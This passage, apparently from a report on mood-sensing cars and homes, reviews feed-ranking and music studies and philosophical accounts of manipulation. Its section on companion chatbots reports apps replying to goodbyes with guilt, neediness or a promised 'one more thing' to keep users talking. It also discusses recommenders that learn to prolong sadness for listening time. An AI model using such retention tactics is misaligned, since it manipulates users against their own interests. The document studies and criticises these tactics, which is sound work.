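Facebook's researchers deliberately changed the emotional content of the feed. An ordinary feed can do this as a side effect of ranking posts by how likely people are to react to them, for the reasons given in the previous section. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this for 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

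The tweets chosen for engagement made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.37 for political tweets alone. They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger because they assumed that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back, and that people come back when a feed makes them feel good.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by these answers, the top ten provoked less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, partly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side.

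The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also read and rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The increase in anger may be much smaller than 0.27 standard deviations for someone who barely glances at an infuriating post.

Later work on the same platform looks at values instead of emotions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with people's own. In a repeat of the study, this second correlation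 was slightly positive for Republicans but still negative for Democrats.

The researchers suspect that arguments are partly responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies matched much less, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers recorded only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people and call for an experiment to test the explanation. If they are right, a similar problem could arise in a car. Software that rewards conversation would count a commuter's repeated requests to stop suggesting coffee as success.

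### Reranking hostile posts

Milli and colleagues compared posts that an existing ranking had selected. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking themselves. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X ran a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension began moving posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms. One treatment group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more.

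Short surveys inside the feed asked people how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness than their control group. Those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness than theirs. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. A survey at the end of the experiment, which asked about emotions on social media over the previous week, found no significant difference, but feelings towards the other party still differed by a little over 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

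About 74% of participants said the extension made no noticeable difference to their time on X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This is the clearest evidence in this section that software can shift people's emotions without their noticing how. But everyone had installed the extension and agreed to take part, so they knew something might change.

The main weakness is that the surveys appeared close to the altered part of the feed, so they measured a reaction to something a person had just seen or missed. Such a reaction is closer to an emotion than a mood. The sample also included only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

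A longer experiment found no change in well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or replaced divisive content. Taken together, they reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, but people who saw them reported more negative experiences on the platforms. These people also spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and 0.32 minutes a day more on X.

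Stray and colleagues designed most of the rankings to reduce political hostility, so the result doesn't show that a ranking aimed at mood would fail. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and the final survey had only 3,739 responses.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Another way to find out how much a feed affects people is to take it away, which is more reliable than only observing users. For *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024) surveyed 252 American users five times a day for a week. Twitter use was associated with lower well-being and more outrage over the next 30 minutes. But bad news can both upset people and send them to Twitter, and a survey can't fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of Twitter.

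In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random who would leave. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

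Leaving Facebook improved this combined measure by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up about two places. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training and cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 on average. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

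Participants knew they had left the platform, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. Fewer than 1% of the people Facebook and Instagram invited completed the study, which limits how far the results apply to other users. Participants also spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment largely compares Facebook with apps such as YouTube and TikTok. A break from all of them might have a different effect.

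Allcott and colleagues also collected seven earlier experiments, whose weighted average effect was 0.11, nearly twice their own Facebook result. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and striking results tend to get more attention, so there is reason to expect some of the effects found in groups of 12 to 60 simulator drivers to shrink in larger trials.

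| Study | People | What changed | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 689,003 | Fewer emotional posts for a week | Emotional words people wrote | At most 0.02 standard deviations |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 | Ranking by engagement instead of time | Anger after each post | 0.27 standard deviations more |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | More or fewer hostile posts for a week | Anger while scrolling | About 5 points in 100, up or down |
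| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five new rankings for six months | Well-being | None found |
| Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 | Five extra weeks off Facebook | Happiness, depression and anxiety over four weeks | 0.06 standard deviations better |

Effects are clearest when researchers ask people how they feel within moments of seeing a post, and small or absent when they ask about whole weeks. The studies differ in other ways too, but this pattern would be expected if content mostly provokes short emotions without changing moods. A car that measures its playlist's success by the driver's facial expression two minutes later could therefore record a large effect even if the music didn't change how she felt that evening.

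### Music by the clock and by mood

*Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference* (Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust, 2021) analysed more than two billion plays on Spotify and found that listening fell into five blocks: morning, afternoon, evening, night, and late night to early morning. According to research summarised in *Music we move to*, people favour loud, energetic and positive music in the morning, faster and more danceable music in the afternoon, and the quietest and slowest music at night. *Here comes the sun* reports that the musical features of popular songs also vary with the weather.

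These patterns are a baseline that mood detectors should outperform. A car that plays quiet songs at 11 p.m. may seem to be responding to the driver's mood, when a system using only the time of day would have picked the same songs.

Listening data can't show whether sad music relieves a low mood or prolongs it. *Here comes the sun* notes that people use music to release emotions as well as to match or change a mood, and all three motives could lead someone to play the same sad song. If the commuter plays sad songs every evening for a month, they may be consoling her or keeping her miserable, or she may just like them. To find out, researchers would have to decide at random which evenings she hears them and ask how she feels that night and the next morning. Until a carmaker has such evidence for its own system, it shouldn't assume that it is kind to match a driver's sadness or to replace her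 sad songs with cheerful ones.

Zeng (2025) tested mood-based recommendation in *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, an undergraduate thesis from the University of Illinois. Participants rated two recommendations without knowing which was which. One came from a standard system based on songs they already liked, and the other also took account of the mood they wanted. The mood-based recommendation got significantly better ratings.

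Zeng's method places each song on two scales from 0 to 1, valence and energy, and measures its distance *D* from the desired mood. The chance of choosing a song is proportional to

e^(−*D*/*k*)

where *k* controls how strictly the system follows the mood. If *k* is 0.2, a song that matches the mood exactly is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one half a unit away. If *k* is 5, the value in one of the thesis's illustrations, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. A product could therefore ask for a person's mood and then almost ignore it, and nobody could tell from the screen.

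The system had no detector and relied on people to enter the mood themselves, so its success is evidence for asking people for the mood. The ratings measure how much people liked the recommendations, not whether their mood changed.

Evidence from daily life is only starting to appear. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026) describes 21 days in which participants wore sensors during everyday listening and used Spotify playlists for relaxation, reflection or motivation. Such data can link music to bodily reactions outside the laboratory, but they don't test a system that responds to the listener, because the researchers had chosen the playlists in advance. *MeloTune* (2026) presents an app that chooses music based on a predicted mood. In April 2026 the developers were still planning its evaluation and intended to judge its accuracy against people's own mood reports.

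### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

Unlike a song or a post, a talking assistant can respond when someone tries to leave. The closest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model simulated a user who chatted briefly and then said they were leaving.

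In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt, neediness or hints that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, never did this, so companion chatbots can be built without such replies. The companies' business models may explain the difference, but a comparison of six apps can't prove it.

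The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye, after which they could leave or continue. Those who got a friendly farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who were told by the bot that it had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. The difference in messages is 1.31 standard deviations, far larger than any effect in the feed experiments, although it measures what people did and not how they felt.

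People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a sample of people who answered a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed polite even to a bot that had pretended to grab their arm. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

Part of the effect comes from comparing a warm farewell, which ends a conversation, with a promise of more information, which invites people to ask what it is. Participants were also paid, typed instead of speaking, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had to be somewhere else, such as picking up a child from school.

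Still, the tactic would be easy to copy in a car. As the commuter parks, the assistant could mention having noticed something about her week. On the road, a reply that draws her back into conversation could distract her at a junction. A carmaker might not learn of the problem from complaints. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read the replies, and the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to quit, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

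### From feeds to cars and living rooms

These findings apply most directly when a car or home selects news, podcasts or posts, because the material is much the same. The goodbye experiments are relevant to spoken assistants, though a voice may be harder to ignore than text. Feed studies provide almost no evidence about light, temperature or scent, since a blue light, for example, doesn't give people something to be angry about the way a hostile post does.

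People may also notice some changes in a car that they wouldn't notice in a feed. Piccardi and colleagues' participants couldn't see the feed they would otherwise have had, and the commuter can't hear the song her car didn't play. She can see the lights dim, but she may not know that the car dimmed them because it had labelled her "stressed". Hiding that reason may be enough to keep her from objecting.

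A car may have more power over people than a feed does, mainly because it is harder to get away from. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, about as long as many commutes, but they could look away or close the page. A commuter can turn the music off, but she can't leave the cabin on a motorway, and her passengers may not have access to the controls.

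A system that adapts to one person could also affect that person much more than the average across people. If it improved the mood of one driver in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and did nothing for the others, the average effect would be 0.05, roughly the effect of leaving Facebook. Sensing the body might help a car identify the drivers who benefit. But the detector described earlier was wrong in 69% of its alerts, so a car relying on it would often act at the wrong moment, which would weaken the effect.

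The biggest unknown is what happens over years. Suppose a playlist improves the commuter's mood by 5 points out of 100 on each of 200 evenings in a year. If the effect is gone by morning, she has had 200 slightly better evenings. If 2% of each improvement lasts and builds up, she gains 20 points over the year, though the 0.1 points added each evening would be far too small for a short experiment to detect. The same arithmetic applies if the system makes her slightly more irritable or a little less able to calm herself without it. Six months of altered feeds didn't produce a detectable change in well-being, which is somewhat reassuring, but that experiment didn't test a system that monitors people's faces and adjusts the room in response.

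Studying one driver for longer wouldn't solve this. If her car switched its mood features on for a random half of her trips, and she made 400 trips a year, she could detect an effect of half a standard deviation in her mood in about four months. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size found for leaving Facebook, would take about 22 years. Only a company that can compare thousands of drivers could detect an effect that small, and it would have to ask them how they felt as well as record how long they listened.

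## Telling attunement from manipulation

Suppose a carmaker compares thousands of drivers and finds that its mood features make them slightly happier. A critic could still object that the car manipulated them, because people can be manipulated for their own good. The carmaker would answer that the car is attuned to its drivers, meaning it adjusts to their state in ways that serve goals they have or would endorse. Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about how to define this precisely, and whether the commuter's car counts as manipulative depends on the definition.

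### Why light and music are hard cases

The commuter's car does much the same thing as a friend who lowers the lights and puts on gentle music when she visits after a bad day. The friend offers no argument for feeling calmer, and the commuter may not notice the change, but few people would call this manipulation.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains the difficulty with defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means cutting out deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal adverts do, the definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their targets still deliberate. If it covers every influence other than giving reasons, the definition includes dressing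 up for a job interview and showing someone a graphic film about texting at the wheel. Treating emotions as part of reason doesn't help, because we would still have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative.

A carmaker that chooses the light level most likely to make the commuter buy coffee has to answer for that choice, even though a cabin has to have some level of light. The carmaker might argue that this necessity means the choice can't be manipulative. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, make a similar argument. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample set in a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview, and the accidental bumps among other passengers don't excuse what Jones did.

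### Hidden influence

One especially influential account, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The influence may act on beliefs, desires, emotions or habits. It counts as hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on.

People's assumptions about why they are being influenced matter for cars. Smokers may not know the psychology behind a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, but they can guess why it is there. They would rightly feel manipulated if the alcohol industry had paid officials to put it there to turn smokers into drinkers. The friend passes this test because the commuter can easily guess why the lights are low. She is much less likely to guess that her car dimmed the lights because a camera labelled her "stressed", or that a coffee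 shop pays for the car's suggestions.

In this account, hidden influence is more worrying when it exploits a weakness or targets an individual. An Australian newspaper reported in 2017 that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt like failures. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting, but Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative. They don't consider Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road manipulative, since nothing about the messages is hidden. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills. A car that waits until its driver is worn down before trying to influence them is close to this.

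The main objection is that people also manipulate each other openly. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* cites several examples from other philosophers. In one, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know about such pressure can weigh it and defend themselves. In their view, pressure that people can't resist is coercion, and people who can resist but don't have acted on bad reasons.

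That reply works better for words than for music. If the commuter knows why her car is playing slow songs, she can object to them, but they may slow her breathing anyway.

Klenk also objects that the secrecy account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim was. A carmaker could then respond to complaints by telling drivers to pay more attention. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed in a particular case.

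*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats secrecy as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots, defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Including the objective in the definition helps with light and music, because a friend who adjusts them may influence someone unnoticed without hiding the purpose.

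### Pushing someone away from an ideal

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle judges influence by its direction rather than its secrecy. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting that the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Lying has the same structure, since a liar says something they believe is false, whether or not it is.

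In one of Noggle's examples of manipulation, Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her of possible layoffs while they discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, so that her anxiety will make her give in. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. By contrast, someone who vividly describes starving children to make a listener sad is not manipulating if they think sadness is the right response. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". The friend's gentle music is also non-rational counselling, and so are the dimmed lights if the carmaker sincerely thinks the commuter's anger at a van is out of proportion.

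On this view, sincerity matters so much that a carmaker that truly believed every driver should always be calm could never manipulate anyone by calming them. Noggle accepts such results but adds that sincere people can still do wrong in other ways. Similarly, someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is mistaken but isn't lying.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a problem that is more serious for commercial software. Manipulators often want a particular behaviour and don't care whether the victim's beliefs or feelings become worse. Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, so the voters' beliefs are sound. Similarly, a music service that maximises listening time has no target for how sad the commuter should be.

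Noggle's newer theory, published in 2025, may answer part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement. A playlist might then count as manipulation if it kept the commuter listening after she had decided it was making her miserable.

### Indifference to reasons

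In Klenk's own account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this test to reminders in the meditation app Headspace, which are manipulative if the designers chose them only to increase use of the app, but not if they chose them because the reminders show people why a pause is worthwhile.

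Klenk first called this feature carelessness, then changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly. The new word suits software companies better. A team that tests forty playlists to find the one people can't turn off works carefully, but it is indifferent to whether the playlist shows them any reason to keep listening.

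The obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it counts far too much as manipulative. Most sellers don't try to reveal buyers' reasons to them, and parents often steer small children without explaining. Even the friend who picked the music because it soothes people may qualify. Klenk accepts that the definition is broad and replies that "manipulative" should be a neutral description, so that manipulating someone can be perfectly acceptable. That is consistent, but a buyer or regulator still needs a separate argument to show that a car's manipulation is wrong.

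### Hypernudges and hidden incentives

An ordinary nudge treats everyone alike, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung called the data-driven version a "hypernudge". Susser and colleagues explain that digital platforms can keep rearranging each person's choices, using data about that person and patterns from the whole population. A carmaker might learn from other drivers that people with the commuter's habits accept almost any offer on a Thursday evening, a weakness she has never noticed.

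Personalisation can't be the whole problem, because it also improves help, as when a good tutor chooses different exercises for each pupil. Susser and colleagues allow for harmless targeting, since in their account targeting only makes hidden influence worse. But personalisation does make influence harder to check. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Willis on this. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would react to an advert, which makes little sense if the advert was meant for one person at one moment of their day. The company may not even be able to reconstruct what it showed.

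Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions rather than with a single definition, and explain how each dimension might be measured.

The first is incentive. Engineers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the person's mood, the system has an incentive to control that mood. Every mood-steering system has this incentive by design, so it is more useful to check whether the path continues beyond the mood. In a car rewarded for keeping the driver calm, the path ends there. If a music service is rewarded for minutes played, the path runs from the playlist through a commuter's sadness to her listening time, which makes her mood only a means to more listening.

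In this framework, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour serves an objective, so software can have intent without having a mind. One way to test for intent is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If software stopped playing sad songs once they no longer kept people listening, that would suggest it had been choosing them for that purpose.

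Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable because people misunderstand software and tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Harm means that the person would have been better off without the influence, so judging it requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. For the commuter, that might be silence, the radio, or the playlist she would have chosen herself.

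The strongest objection to the framework is that its dimensions don't settle whether a system is manipulating someone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about which changes are harmful. They also mention a proposal to protect a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as beliefs and moods, that a system should have no incentive to change. A strict version would rule out steering moods. They reply that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender to help them learn more mathematics. They suggest asking users beforehand what they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change.

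### Five versions of the car

The definitions are easier to compare using specific cases. In all five versions, the detector is right about how the driver feels. In the first, the commuter presses a button marked "calm". In the second, the car calms her by default, which is stated only in the manual. In the third, her music service prolongs her sadness because it has learned that sad songs keep her listening. In the fourth, the car suggests a sponsored coffee stop when she is worn down. In the fifth, a courier's employer, without telling him, has the van brighten its cabin when he is tired so that he keeps working.

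The table shows whether each version counts as manipulation under each account, except that Yeung's column shows whether it is a hypernudge. The verdicts apply the accounts to cases their authors didn't discuss.

| Version | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Yeung | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming on request | No | No | Strictly yes, but acceptable | No | No: open, and she consented |
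| Calming by default | Yes, if the carmaker keeps it quiet on purpose | No, if the carmaker thinks calm suits the situation | Yes, perhaps acceptable | Yes | Unclear: covert, but perhaps harmless |
| Prolonging sadness | Yes, if someone means to hide it | Only if someone knows the sadness is excessive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tests show intent |
| Sponsored stop | Yes, unless the car discloses the trigger and the payment | Yes, if it relies on her poor judgement when tired | Yes, if the carmaker chose this method only because it sells | Yes | Yes, if she is worse off |
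| Brightening the courier's cabin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it adapts to him | Yes |

The accounts agree most in the courier's case. His tiredness is a good reason to stop, his employer wants him to ignore it, and he doesn't know what the light is for. If the employer announced the policy, Susser and colleagues would no longer call it manipulation, though it might be coercion if he could lose his job for refusing. Noggle and Klenk would still call it manipulation. The announcement wouldn't make it wiser for him to keep driving, and the employer would still have chosen the light because it works, not because it shows him a reason to go on. A notice in the cabin would therefore satisfy Susser and colleagues, but the light could still keep him driving while tired, which is the main danger.

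The two accounts disagree about default calming for a different reason. Noggle considers what the carmaker thinks is good for the driver, while Susser and colleagues consider what the driver can find out. A carmaker that means well but hides the feature would pass Noggle's test and fail theirs. It could easily pass both by explaining the feature when the driver first uses the car.

The sad playlist raises the question of whether software can manipulate when nobody intended it to. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it, and Noggle only if someone meant to lead the listener astray. If an algorithm discovered the pattern by itself and no employee noticed, the company may not count as manipulative under either account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to close this gap, including dropping the requirement of intent and calling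 the software manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent such behaviour. The second is fairer to companies that do take care, and it gives the others a reason to check what their software has learned.

Whether the sponsored stop is manipulative depends on details that a buyer can investigate. Klenk's test is whether the carmaker chose this kind of suggestion because it would show the driver a good reason to take a break, which a tired driver often has. Records of how the company tested its suggestions could help answer that. If it kept whichever wording and timing sold the most coffee, it was probably indifferent to whether she saw any reason to stop. Her tiredness also matters. The encyclopedia mentions Michael Cholbi's argument that people whose self-control has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

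### The case for empathic machines

Defenders of these systems can argue that much human care, such as a friend's, works through tone of voice, touch, light and music, and that it would be strange to demand an argument each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts even everyday ways of easing someone's insecurity as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Sarah Buss similarly argues that romance often involves behaviour that people could fairly call manipulative and that an autonomous person wouldn't want to give up.

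They can add that no cabin is emotionally neutral. Traffic, warning chimes and radio adverts already affect the commuter's mood, regardless of how she feels. Detecting her distress and responding gently may be more respectful than playing the same advert to everybody. Some people also can't easily ask for help, such as the listeners with dementia for whom LUCID designed its music service. A rule that allowed only requested changes would exclude some of those who could benefit most.

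Andrew McStay of Bangor University has studied this technology for years, including in the books *Emotional AI* (2018) and *Automating Empathy* (2023). McStay describes the machines as having a weak form of empathy, in that they sense signs of emotion and respond suitably without sharing the feeling or caring about the person. This is a useful middle position. On this view, a car can respond helpfully to a driver's distress, but it can't be assumed to act in the driver's interests.

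The comparison with the friend fails because a carmaker may not be acting in the commuter's interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people. A friend can soothe the commuter without asking because their friendship includes that kind of care and the friend will stop if she winces. A carmaker has a commercial relationship with her, and its software may misread the wince. The defenders' case is therefore weaker for a system that earns money from what she does next than for one that has nothing to sell.

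### Does safety justify steering a driver who hasn't asked?

An angry driver can kill other people, so the reasons for calming her go beyond her own good. The angry drivers in Jeon's study didn't see themselves as being at greater risk, which is a reason not to wait for a driver to ask. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, trying too hard to influence others. Her example of the opposite vice is making no attempt to stop someone from driving home drunk.

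Most philosophers who discuss the question accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but a great enough benefit can outweigh it. If so, an honest method is better whenever it would work as well.

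That condition is hard to meet for a car that tries to change its driver's mood. A speed warning might protect the commuter just as well, and its purpose is obvious. A carmaker also can't justify secretly influencing drivers with a safety benefit it hasn't demonstrated, and the experiments on coloured light didn't reliably find one.

Asking for permission while the commuter is merging could be dangerous, but the car can ask when she first sets it up. If she agrees then, while relaxed, that it should calm her whenever she gets angry, it can do so later without interrupting her. This resembles a case in the encyclopedia in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and a friend manipulates her into not going back. In both cases, the influence supports a choice the person has already made. Some philosophers still think the friend wrongs Tonya a little, and would prefer an open method.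 The car can be open by telling the commuter what it is doing when it dims the lights.

Safety also justifies fewer interventions than a carmaker might want. It could justify calming a furious driver at 110 kilometres an hour, but not playing a melancholy playlist, showing a coffee advert, or anything the car does when parked. Calming her purely for her own benefit, without her agreement, is paternalism. Massimo Renzo argues that this imposes someone else's goal on her, even when that goal is her happiness. The driver's agreement also doesn't cover her passengers.

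### Feelings that tell people something true

Noggle borrows an idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions direct attention. Fear makes someone notice the tornado. If the commuter is angry every evening, her anger may be drawing her attention to a journey that is too long or an employer who treats her badly. A car that soothes her each time could help her put up with a situation she ought to change. Better technology wouldn't remove this problem, because the more effectively the car soothed her, the easier the situation would be to tolerate.

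A good reply is that emotions are often wrong, or last longer than they are useful. Ten minutes after the van cuts in, the commuter's anger no longer helps her and may make her drive worse. People have always used music, walks and conversation to get over such feelings, and a calmer person may think more clearly about whether to change jobs. On Noggle's account, soothing an excessive emotion moves it towards its ideal setting. But the software would have to identify which emotions are excessive, and a detector that can barely recognise anger can't determine whether the anger is justified.

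A second worry is authenticity, or whether a mood is really the person's own. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, regard the threat to autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss. Their longer article quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own flat so that they reflect his taste, even though a decorator might do it better. Someone could feel the same about their mood for an evening. But asking for calming music is itself a choice, as hiring the decorator would be, so the worry applies mainly to moods that a system chose without being asked.

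No experiment in the earlier sections tested whether years of being soothed make people less likely to act on a justified complaint. Until one does, designers can reduce the risk by telling people what the system has detected. The car could soothe the commuter on the road and tell her once a month that it had labelled her "stressed" on 14 of 20 journeys home. It should present this as an estimate and let her decide whether the cause is her job, the traffic or the evening sun.

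### Four questions to ask

Buyers and regulators can judge these systems even though philosophers disagree on how to define manipulation. Anne Barnhill, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests identifying the feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and asking whether that feature is a problem. Together, the accounts above support four such ethical questions. The EU AI Act has its own legal test.

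What a system is rewarded for is better evidence of whose goal it serves than its marketing is. If a car is rewarded for the effect that changing the driver's mood has on time spent using the system, sales or hours worked, then somebody else's goal is involved. That isn't always wrong, but the driver should know whose goal it is.

One test is whether people still accept the influence once they know about it. A carmaker can check this by telling drivers exactly what triggers each change and who pays for it, then counting how many switch the feature off. "I dimmed the lights because you seemed tense" would probably bother few people, but "I suggested this café because you seemed too tired to say no" would bother most. Passing this test isn't enough, as the courier's case shows.

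One test of manipulation is whether the person can refuse without penalty. An off switch does not offer a free choice if it also disables navigation or reports a courier to his manager. Refusal should also last. If a commuter turns down calming music on Monday, the car should not try to get around her answer with a gentler version on Tuesday.

One way to tell attunement from manipulation is to ask who gains when the attempt to change someone's mood fails. A friend who puts on music that doesn't help gains nothing and turns it off. If a car's "calm" button doesn't work, the carmaker has an annoyed customer and a reason to improve it. But a sponsored coffee stop or a melancholy playlist can make money even when it does the commuter no good, so the company has to be willing to lose money to fix it.

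## Getting consent in a shared car or home

Suppose a carmaker explains its mood features properly and a commuter agrees to them. She then drives with her nine-year-old son in the back seat and a colleague beside her. The microphone picks up all three people and the lights dim for everyone, but only she has agreed to the features.

Smart home researchers use the term "bystanders", which *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) defines as people whose data a device collects although they neither own the device nor have meaningful control over it. They can include partners, children, guests, tenants, cleaners and carers. A mood-steering system affects bystanders more than a security camera does, because it tries to change how they feel as well as recording them. If it changes the colour of the room, a guest can't avoid the effect by turning away, as they could with a camera.

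### Why the owner can't agree for everyone

The person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use, according to research cited in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK. A carer who dislikes a lamp that reads her face has to raise it with her employer. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) notes that companies write their privacy policies for owners and rarely explain what happens to other people's data. In the apps examined in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026), only the main account could delete data, so a guest would have to ask the host to do it.

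Li, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34 who had driven in China and Canada. One driver recalled a passenger asking whether the cabin camera was monitoring him. The driver didn't know, but told him it was nothing to worry about. Others had felt uncomfortable with a car's sensors but rode in it anyway because their companions wanted to. Many thought a car's owner also owned the data about its passengers, and several were surprised to learn that manufacturers had access to it.

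The eighteen interviews show why a passenger's silence is poor evidence of consent. The passenger may be staying quiet out of politeness, and the driver may not know what the car records. So few interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and they covered cabin sensors in general, not only emotion sensing.

### What people say they would accept

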